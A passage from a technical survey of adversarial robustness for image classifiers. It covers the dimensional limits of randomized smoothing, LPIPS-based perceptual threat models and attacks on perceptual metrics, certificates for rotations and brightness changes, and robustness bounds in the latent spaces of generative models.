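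as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. A noise level of 0.5 and a vote share of 97.7%, for example, give a radius of 1.

The proof assumes the worst base classifier that could have produced the vote. Of all regions that contain a share p of the noisy copies, a half space loses votes fastest when the input moves. Moving the input by r straight towards the flat boundary reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Only one direction affects the share, so d doesn't appear in the formula.

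In d dimensions, the corners of an L-infinity ball of radius ε are at an L-2 distance of ε√d from its center, so an L-2 certificate of radius r covers an L-infinity ball of radius r/√d.

| Image | Coordinates | L-infinity radius from an L-2 radius of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.66/255 |

A radius of 0.66/255 is less than one brightness step, so the ball contains no 8-bit image except the original. Certifying a much larger radius takes a lot of noise. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies an L-2 radius of at most 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Covering 8/255 at this image size takes an L-2 radius of 12.2, so σ must be at least 3.2 times the whole range from black to white.

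### Why a different kind of noise does not help

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three groups proved limits on this idea.

Kumar and colleagues considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Their worst-case base classifier looks only at the sum of the coordinates. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums, the noise in that sum grows only as √d but the attacker's shift grows as d, so the attacker overcomes the noise once ε reaches a small multiple of σ/√d. For a general L-p norm with p above 2, the largest radius that the vote shares p₁ and p₂ of the top two labels can certify is at most

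$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\; d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

With two classes and a 99% vote, this is about three times what Gaussian noise certifies, whatever the dimension. Uniform noise between −b and b is worse, with an L-infinity radius below 2b/d. Kumar and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that the shape of the noise made almost no difference to the vote at a fixed σ, so choosing a different shape would not compensate by raising the vote.

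*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows the coordinates of the noise to depend on one another. If a guarantee must hold for every base classifier, no classifier may be able to distinguish the noise from a copy shifted by an allowed change. The noise must therefore be wide in every direction that the attacker can use. The corners of the L-infinity ball provide at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions, and each corner is far from the center in L-2 distance. Adding up the noise needed in all these directions shows that the variance in 99% of coordinates must grow in proportion to d.

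The theorem's constants are loose, so it is more useful as a scaling law than as an estimate of the noise required. For 224 by 224 images, a radius of 8/255 and a vote of 75% to 25%, it requires root-mean-square noise of only 0.61 per coordinate, while Gaussian noise would have to reach 18. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an L-2 radius by √d gives close to the best L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify.

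The most general theorem is in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020). It covers every norm and lets the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from one input to the next. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

- **Robustness.** If a label has a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at x, it still has at least 1/2 at every point within ε of x.
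- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares at the two inputs that differ by at least ℓ.

When s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, they prove that

$$\epsilon \le K\,\Big(\frac{s}{\ell}\Big)^{1/4}\,\frac{1}{C_2},$$

where K is another constant and C₂, the cotype-2 constant, depends only on the norm. It is the smallest C for which any vectors v₁, …, v_m satisfy

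$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_j \pm v_j\Big\| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{C}\,\Big(\sum_j \|v_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

when the signs are random. Let the vectors be d steps of length 1, one along each coordinate. In L-2, their signed sum always has length √d, which matches the right-hand side with C = 1. In L-infinity, the signed sum has length 1, so C must be at least √d. For L-p norms with p above 2, C₂ grows as d^(1/2−1/p), and for L-1 and L-2 it stays constant.

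No norm has a C₂ much larger than √d, so L-infinity is close to the worst case. Under these conditions, no norm allows the radius to grow with dimension. This limit also applies to Wasserstein-1 distance, because it is a norm on the differences between images with the same total brightness.

### What the theorems assume

All three theorems concern certificates that use only the vote shares at x and must therefore hold for any base classifier with those vote shares. The theorems do not show that a smoothed classifier is vulnerable beyond its certified radius, and they do not apply to methods that examine the network's weights.

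| | Noise covered | What the guarantee may use |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identical in each coordinate | Vote shares of the top two labels |
| Blum and colleagues | Any distribution, the same at every input | The gap between those shares |
| Yang and colleagues | Any distribution, free to vary with the input | Vote share in a two-class problem |

Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition is fairly strong in L-infinity, though they describe it as very mild. Two images that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, so the scheme must preserve that difference under noise, which a classifier of large photographs does not need to do.

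Cohen and colleagues use this in their argument about resolution. A 224 by 224 image has 49 pixels for each pixel of a 32 by 32 version. Averaging blocks of 49 pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by seven, so a classifier that shrinks the image first can tolerate seven times as much noise, even when that noise hides individual pixels. Its L-2 radius is then seven times as large, which brings its L-infinity radius back up to that of the small image.

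Kumar and colleagues tested this argument on CIFAR-10 images at widths of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and certified radii did grow with resolution. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same noise level, the L-2 radius hardly increased, and the L-infinity radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d. They suggest that people use high-resolution datasets mainly for tasks that need the detail. The effect of the ambient dimension therefore depends on how much of the image is redundant for the task.

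The same distinction explains the earlier apparent disagreement about L-2. Xia and colleagues rely on an upper bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension. The bound falls as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, which requires less noise per pixel as the image grows.

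### Attempts to get round the limits

The most direct way around the theorems is to use more information than the vote share. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier method that gathers many more statistics about the base classifier but takes about 100 times as much computation. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, review several later methods. Some use the gradient of the vote share, which increases the radii by a limited amount and requires a lot of computation. Another, double sampling, takes a second vote under a truncated noise distribution and can certify an L-2 radius that grows as √d. Dividing that radius by √d would give an L-infinity radius that stays constant as d grows, which is what defenders want, though the second vote adds computation.

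*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that also uses the base classifier's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The theorems do not cover this method either, but it requires the defender to know something about the network's internals, which ordinary smoothing does not.

Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies when the noise changes from one input to another. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level may vary as long as it is constant throughout each certified region. Varying it is meant to certify both small and large radii well, whereas a single noise level favours one or the other.

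Xia and colleagues' method has the same name but works differently. They split an image into two interleaved half-size images, smooth each one separately and add the votes. The certified L-2 radius is the sum of the two halves' radii divided by √2. If each half's radius is as large as the whole image's would be, the certified radius increases by 41%. This gain is useful, but it is a constant factor, and it depends on the classifier performing well on half the pixels.

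Another approach projects images onto a lower-dimensional space before adding noise. Changes perpendicular to that space then have no effect, so the certified region can extend much further in those directions. This uses the low intrinsic dimension of the data, but it doesn't necessarily enlarge the L-infinity radius. If the space includes overall brightness, as it would for photographs, an attacker who brightens every pixel by ε still moves the projected image by ε√d. The radius improves only if the classifier can tolerate more noise in that direction.

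Recent work has also tried to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and looks for ways to share information between images. In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still used the standard bound, which depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the radius. Certificates that need less computation make smoothing more practical, but their L-infinity radii remain subject to the same limits.

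## Distances that imitate human perception

A Wasserstein ball allows small shifts of an image but no overall brightening, while a typical L-infinity ball does the reverse. People hardly notice either change when it is slight. A definition based on human perception would allow both, along with every other change that people cannot see.

### The ideal set and its stand-in

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi separate the ideal definition from the one they can compute. The ideal definition uses a true perceptual distance d*(x, x′), which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold ε* below which people cannot tell them apart. The threshold may vary between images. The allowed set contains every x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*, so it excludes visible alterations that keep the true label, such as a bright sticker in one corner. Nobody can compute d*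 without asking people about each image.

Their stand-in is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS compares the activations, or internal outputs, that two images produce in a trained network. At each position in layer l, the network outputs a list of numbers, one for each kind of pattern that the layer responds to. Scale every list to length 1 and call the result ĝ_l(x). If the layer is w_l positions wide and h_l high, then

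$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Dividing by the layer's size stops large layers from dominating the distance. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, LPIPS uses five layers whose outputs are never negative, so the distance cannot exceed √10 (about 3.2). The original version of LPIPS also applies weights fitted to human judgements, so its values are on a different scale.

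The neural perceptual threat model replaces d* with d. An attack succeeds if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gives x′ a label other than c(x), so this is a corrupted-instance definition. The network that computes d can be the classifier itself (a self-bounded attack) or a separate one (an externally bounded attack).

### Attacking and training with LPIPS

An LPIPS ball has an irregular shape, so returning to it after every step is expensive. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) instead penalises images outside the ball. If z_i is the classifier's score for label i and y is the correct label, LPA maximises

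$$\max_{i\ne y}\big(z_i(x')-z_y(x')\big) - \lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\epsilon\big).$$

1. Add a little random noise to x.
2. Find the direction of pixel changes that raises this objective fastest.
3. Make a small trial move in that direction and measure how quickly the LPIPS distance grows. Use that rate to take a step of a chosen LPIPS length, which shrinks from ε to ε/10 over the run.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 (40 times in the tests). If the image ends up outside the ball, multiply λ by 10. Do five such runs, starting with λ = 0.01.
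5. If the image is still outside, move it back by Newton's method, which usually takes two or three steps.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses LPIPS balls in the nested problem of Mądry and colleagues. It attacks only the training images the classifier already gets right. To save time, it uses a single ten-step run in which λ rises from 1 to 10 and omits the final projection back onto the ball.

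On CIFAR-10, adding the omitted return step cut one PAT classifier's accuracy against four other attacks combined from 21.9% to 5.8%. Much of the robustness at a nominal training radius of 0.5 therefore came from training on changes larger than that radius.

### The human study and the results of 2021

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with the judgments of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw two images for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and decided whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths. The average AlexNet-based LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Even LPIPS from an untrained network did better than L-2. These are averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS can still be wrong about individual images.

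The study also showed that an LPIPS ball contains visible changes. People noticed LPA's changes 27% of the time at radius 0.5 and 45% of the time at radius 1. They noticed L-infinity attacks at 4/255 11% of the time, and reported a change in 4% of identical pairs.

The main test of PAT used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and five attacks: L-infinity, L-2, StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly), ReColorAdv (which alters colours) and an attack on the frequencies that JPEG files store. A classifier gets credit for an image under "all five" only if it withstands every attack on that image.

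| Training | Unaltered | L-2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L-2 | 75.3% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT had not trained on any of the five attacks, and its advantage over L-2 training came mainly from shifts and colour changes. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 16.5 points lower than that of an undefended network. Even this classifier, the most robust in the study, was right on only 2.4% of images under the perceptual definition itself.

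### Progress since 2021

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) added a penalty for very different internal outputs from two altered copies of the same image. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. It expressed each accuracy as a percentage of what a small network achieves when trained against that exact attack.

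Models trained on LPIPS attacks had the two highest worst-case scores, but these were only 3.30 with the new penalty and 3.04 without it. Every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. A model trained on L-1, L-2 and L-infinity attacks together had the highest average score, 67.8. Longer perceptual training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the model became less robust to elastic attacks, which warp the image. *Position* (2024) still says that combining LPIPS training with a penalty gives the best robustness to unforeseen attacks, and notes that a stronger penalty lowers ordinary accuracy.

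Other defences don't use a perceptual distance. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) turns a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, into a classifier. It reports 89.45% accuracy under StAdv without training on that attack. Such figures may be too high, because these defences are randomised and attacking them properly takes a lot of compute. *ADBM* (2024) used a stronger attack on DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them, and cut its robust accuracy from a reported 71.29% to 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes earlier gains from diffusion models as overestimated. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) updates the defence as new types of attack appear instead of trying to cover them all in advance.

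Some researchers have gone back to asking people. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected 17,300 human ratings of adversarial images from six attacks that are not constrained to a norm ball. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) measures its attacks with LPIPS but treats the distance only as closeness to the source image, because a claim about human perception would need a separate test.

### Attacks on the distance itself

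LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, so small, deliberate changes to an image can distort the measured distance. An LPIPS ball can therefore include visible changes that get too small a distance and leave out invisible changes that get too large a distance, even though an attacker could use them.

It is easy to produce changes that people cannot see but that a metric assigns a large distance. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three 64 by 64 images, each a reference and two distorted versions. In every set, all the human judges had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer version until the metric ranked it as the more distant one. The table gives the share of rankings they reversed, among those where the metric had first agreed with the judges. SSIM is an older formula based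 on local image statistics, and DISTS is another network-based metric.

| Metric | Multi-step attack, up to about 4/255 per value | Changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L-2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |

LPIPS agreed with people on 92% of the unaltered sets and L-2 on 80%, but LPIPS was also much easier to attack. An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the metric, because images made to mislead the AlexNet version of LPIPS also reversed up to 43% of the correct rankings by a version based on another network.

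The newer DreamSim metric combines three large networks and agrees with people on 96.2% of comparisons in the NIGHTS dataset. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, lowered this agreement to 46.3% with L-2 changes of length 0.5 and to 0.9% with changes of length 2. Another test used changes of length 1, which can amount to less than one brightness step per value. These raised the average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, a distance typical of images with different content.

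A classifier could also meet a self-bounded definition and still be vulnerable to tiny pixel changes. Suppose it computes its scores from φ(x), and no score changes by more than K per unit of LPIPS distance. If the top label leads by more than 2Kε, no image in the LPIPS ball of radius ε can change it. This certificate doesn't depend on the ambient dimension, but a network could obtain it by making φ very sensitive to tiny pixel changes. Those changes would then fall outside the ball, where a real attacker could still use them.

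Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their main tests by measuring every attack with the same AlexNet. The choice of network makes a large difference. The strongest self-bounded version of LPA left one PAT classifier with 39.6% accuracy at radius 0.25. The AlexNet-bounded version left it with 2.4% at radius 0.5, a radius they treat as comparable because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large.

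### Distances that resist attack

*R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues also built LipSim, a metric whose robustness can be proved. Each layer of its network is 1-Lipschitz, so two outputs are never further apart in L-2 distance than their inputs. The distance between images x and x′ is 1 − ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩, where f(x) is the network's final output scaled to length 1 and the brackets denote the dot product. Changing an image by δ then changes its distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂.

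One version of LipSim matched human judgments on 82.9% of image comparisons. It certified a correct answer for 66.4% of comparisons against L-2 changes of length 0.14, and for 23.5% at length 0.42. These certificates apply to the comparisons, not to a classifier's label.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, did much better without proofs, by adversarially training CLIP and then fitting it to human comparisons. Their results on NIGHTS were:

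| Metric | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | L-2, length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, but here it raised CLIP's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3% even before the fitting. Robustness was much weaker on a second dataset, where the best agreement under L-infinity attack was about 30%. Croce and colleagues also tested a filter that finds pornographic images by comparing them with known examples. Attacks of up to 8/255 cut the share of these images it recognised from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with a robust version.

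### What a perceptual ball inherits

For a small change δ, the LPIPS distance is approximately ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. A small LPIPS ball is therefore roughly an ellipsoid. If the network stretches changes in some direction by a factor s, the ball extends a distance ε/s in that direction. It excludes a harmful change of L-2 length r in that direction only if s is greater than ε/r. For the ball to exclude harmful changes in the thousands of directions in which photographs hardly vary, the network would have to stretch all of those directions strongly while barely stretching natural variations such as small shifts.

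A limit on stretching makes this harder. If the network stretches no change by more than a factor L, an LPIPS-type ball of radius ε contains the whole L-2 ball of radius ε/L and inherits any failure there. For LipSim,

$$1-\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle = \tfrac12\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2 \le \tfrac12\|x-x'\|_2^2,$$

so a LipSim ball of radius ε contains the L-2 ball of radius √(2ε).

Concentration of measure carries over to LipSim in the same way. For random 32 by 32 images and a 1% error rate, half the inputs fail at an L-2 radius of 0.93, which becomes a LipSim radius of 0.43. LipSim distances run from 0 to 2, so this result is informative only if random images are much further apart than 0.43 under LipSim. LPIPS has no comparable limit, because scaling activations to length 1 can greatly magnify a change where the activations are close to zero.

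The ideal definition also contains small L-2 balls, because people cannot see a sufficiently small change in any direction. A perceptual distance that excludes one of these changes is inaccurate, and an attacker can still use that change. An accurate distance can exclude only visible changes, such as strong noise on a plain background. If a classifier fails within an L-2 radius where every change is invisible, it also fails under any accurate perceptual distance.

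A distance can exclude small changes in harmful directions by measuring them as large, but making the distance robust can also remove this effect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that very small adversarial changes sharply altered the responses of standard networks, while the responses of adversarially trained networks stayed more stable.

In practice, a limit on LPIPS distance excludes little of the usual L-infinity ball. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255 and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. An LPIPS ball large enough to include the typical crop therefore also includes the typical attack. *DASH* (2025) combined several L-p attacks into one that had a higher success rate and a lower LPIPS distance than AdvAD, an attack designed to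 be hard to see.

### The case for perceptual training

Defenders of LPIPS can reply that it can be useful in training even if it doesn't define the right allowed set. L-p distances vary widely between attacks that people find equally noticeable, so an L-p ball that covered shifts and colour changes would have to be enormous. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that enlarging the L-infinity training ball from a radius of 4/255 to 32/255 lowered a network's average score against six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. LPIPS gives similar distances to similarly noticeable attacks, so a moderate radius can cover many of them.

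The results on CIFAR-10 support this. PAT with an AlexNet distance correctly classified 27.8% of images under four attacks together, compared with 21.4% for a network trained directly on all four, and took a quarter of the training time. It was less accurate on unaltered images, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

PAT even beat a network trained specifically on StAdv, by 64.5% to 53.9% under that attack. Doubling the range of shifts in the StAdv training raised that network's score to 76.1%, so PAT's advantage probably came from training on a wider range of changes. The four test attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13, just above PAT's training radius of 1, so PAT had trained on changes of similar perceptual size, though of different kinds. This is good evidence that LPIPS helps to choose training examples, but the low worst-case scores in *MultiRobustBench* show that the resulting robustness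 does not extend to every attack.

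## Changes described by a few parameters

Perceptual distances try to cover every change that people would overlook. A narrower definition names particular changes, such as rotation, and lets the attacker choose only their settings. If a transformation T has k adjustable parameters and Θ is the permitted range of settings, the allowed set is

$$A(x) = \{T(x;t) : t \in \Theta\}, \qquad \Theta \subset \mathbb{R}^k.$$

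An attack is usually counted as successful if h(T(x;t)) differs from c(x), as in the corrupted-instance definition. This assumes that every permitted value of t preserves the true label. For example, rotating a 6 by 30° preserves its label, but rotating it by 180° turns it into a 9.

The altered images can be far from x in any norm. But when k is smaller than the ambient dimension, the set of these images contains no norm ball, so the impossibility results for norm balls don't automatically apply to it.

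### Rotations, shifts and colours

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, use three parameters: an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

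The attacker may rotate the image by up to 30° and shift it by about 10% of its width, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes colour changes with two parameters, contrast c and brightness b, which turn every pixel value x into (1 + c)x + b. Brightening a 224 by 224 image by 40% of the full range moves it an L-2 distance of 155, about 13 times the longest change in the usual 8/255 ball. Brightness attacks of up to this size cut the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network from 74.4% to 18.4%. When the attacker could also change the contrast by up to 40%, accuracy fell to zero.

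### Trying every setting

With three parameters, an attacker can try a grid of settings. Engstrom and colleagues used five values for each shift and 31 for the angle, or 775 combinations per image. The table gives the accuracy of undefended networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
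| Worst of ten random settings | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| All 775 settings | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A small allowed set does not by itself make a classifier robust. The gradient attack did no better than a single random guess because the loss, as a function of the angle and shifts, has many low local peaks. Grid search avoids this problem and needs only the network's outputs.

The grid can still miss errors between its points. On ImageNet, its shifts were 12 pixels apart. A rotation by a small angle Δθ (in radians) moves a pixel at the edge of a w-pixel-wide image by about wΔθ/2, so a grid with steps of about one pixel needs roughly 900 settings for CIFAR-10 and 380,000 for the 299-pixel ImageNet images. The number of settings grows only as about the cube of the image width, but it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each parameter takes ten values and a computer classifies 10,000 images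 a second, checking every setting for one image takes 0.1 seconds with three parameters and about 12 days with ten.

| Parameters | Example | Settings | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rotation and two shifts | 1,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | The same with shear and scaling | 1 million | 100 seconds |
| 10 | Input to a small image generator | 10 billion | 12 days |
| 100 | Input to a larger image generator | 10^100 | Out of reach |

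Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid attack to 59%, and training on the worst of ten random settings raised it to 69%. Engstrom and colleagues reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet by also taking a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of each input.

### Certificates from noise on the parameters

Such a vote can also yield a certificate. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply randomised smoothing to the parameters instead of the pixels. They first assume that applying setting γ and then setting β gives exactly the same image as applying β + γ once. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two labels receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the vote, no setting of length less than

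$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the answer. With σ = 30°, a vote of 84% to 16% certifies rotations of up to about 30°, whatever the number of pixels. If each of k parameters has its own limit, the radius has to reach the corner of a k-dimensional box, which costs a factor of √k. That is 1.7 for three parameters, compared with 388 for the pixel values of a 224 by 224 image.

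Real rotations break the assumption, because a rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions and the program has to blend neighbouring values. Two rotations of 10° give a slightly different image from one of 20°. Fischer and colleagues estimate a bound E on the L-2 size of this difference. They use pixel noise only to cover this blending error, replacing the base classifier with one that is itself smoothed with pixel noise and certified for an L-2 radius of E.

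The nested votes are slow to compute. One CIFAR-10 setting used 200 rotations, with 15,000 noisy copies of each, and took nearly six minutes per image. It certified 25% of images at 30°, using a base network with 56% accuracy. On ImageNet, 6% of images were certified when E covered 99% of images. That figure holds only against an attacker who tries random angles, because Fischer and colleagues estimated the worst blending error from ten sampled angles.

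Certification is harder when a defender receives an image that may already have been rotated. With a norm ball, certifying the received image is enough, because the original lies within the same radius of it. That argument fails for rotations, because rotating an image back does not exactly restore the original. Fischer and colleagues estimated a bound on the resulting error from training data. Using this bound, they could still certify, for 91 of 100 attacked digits, that the classifier's answer was correct and matched its answer for the unseen original.

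Li and colleagues add noise directly to the parameters for brightness, contrast, blur and whole-pixel shifts, because two changes of the same kind applied in a row are equivalent to one change of that kind. For rotation and scaling, they add noise to the pixels instead. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting), certify an L-2 ball around each rotated image, and prove that the images at all angles in between fall inside those balls. The table gives their ImageNet results.

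| Change | Undefended network under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Rotation of up to 30° | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together, smaller ranges | 4.0% | 32.8% |

The certificates are strongest where the noise acts on the parameters. For rotation and scaling, the undefended network's accuracy under the attacks tried was higher than the certified network's guaranteed accuracy, partly because the noise used for rotation lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.4% to 46.2%. *GSmooth* (2022) describes both methods as limited to simple transformations that are easy to analyse.

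### Changes that a generative model describes

Fog and changes in lighting have no simple formula, but a generative model can learn to imitate them. The model, g, turns a list of k numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The attacker alters the code instead of the pixels.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, one of which is an altered version of the other. The allowed set is a ball of codes passed through the generator:

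$$A(x) = \{g(z,x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon\}.$$

They propose two tests of such a set. The set should contain a close approximation of each real altered image, and randomly drawn codes should be likely to produce the real alterations. Neither test requires every image in the set to keep the original label, so a set that is far too large could pass the first.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 12 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and pixelation. Half of the real corruptions had codes of length 3.9 or less, and three quarters had codes of length 10.2 or less. The table gives accuracy under attacks on the code.

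| Training | Unaltered | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On L-infinity attacks | 89.7% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On attacks within the learned set | 94.6% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last network was trained and tested on the same generator, so we would expect it to have some advantage. It is more surprising that L-infinity training beat training on the corruptions themselves. The method also worked on photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions, where the task was to label the material at each point. At the largest radius, training on attacks gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the real lighting variations.

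Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use latent codes to keep attacks close to natural data. They assume that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, called the manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image on this surface that the classifier gets wrong although the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. To find such examples, they trained a separate generator for each class, with codes of ten numbers, and let the attacker change each number by up to 0.3.

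Networks that made fewer ordinary errors also resisted these on-manifold attacks better. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new natural images correctly. Ordinary L-infinity attacks moved images off the manifold almost at right angles, so the nearest point on it was nearly always the original image. More training data reduced on-manifold errors but, without adversarial training, barely affected the success of ordinary attacks.

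### A limit that holds in latent space

Latent codes can have the same concentration problem as pixels. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the prediction-change definition and assumes that each image is g(z), where the latent code z consists of k independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1.

A classifier divides the space of codes into one region per label. Let P_i be the probability of label i, and let a_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − P_i), so the codes with any other label have probability Φ(a_i). Expanding a set of probability Φ(a) by a distance t gives a set of probability at least Φ(a + t), because half spaces expand most slowly under a Gaussian distribution. The codes that have label i but lie within t of another label therefore have probability at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i). Adding over the labels gives

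$$\Pr\big[\text{a code change of length} \le t \text{ changes the answer}\big] \ge \sum_i \big(\Phi(a_i+t) - \Phi(a_i)\big).$$

With ten equally common labels, a change of length 0.36 is enough for half of all images, and 1.81 is enough for 99%, whatever the dimension k. But the typical length of a code is about √k, so the same change is relatively smaller when k is larger.

| Latent dimension k | Typical code length | Change for half the images | Change for 99% |
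|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 21% of the length | 104% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 11% | 57% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6% | 18% |
| 3,072 | 55 | 0.7% | 3.3% |

This bound holds for any generator. To extend it to pixels, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the generator is smooth. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, a code change of length t changes the image by at most Lt. When images are scaled to have the same typical length as codes, this change is small whenever L is much smaller than √k.

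Like the earlier bounds for prediction change, the theorem covers even a perfect classifier. Under the error-region definition, the same inequality gives larger changes. If the classifier errs on 1% of images, a code change of 2.33 is enough to reach an error from half of all images, and a change of 4.65 is enough from 99%.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with real networks, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 that takes 100-number codes. The bound implies that a pixel change of 10% of a typical image's length is enough to alter the answer for a quarter of images. For an adversarially trained network, 0.83% was enough when the altered image had to come from the generator, and 0.20% when it could be any image. Much more robust classifiers on this data would therefore still be consistent with the theorem.

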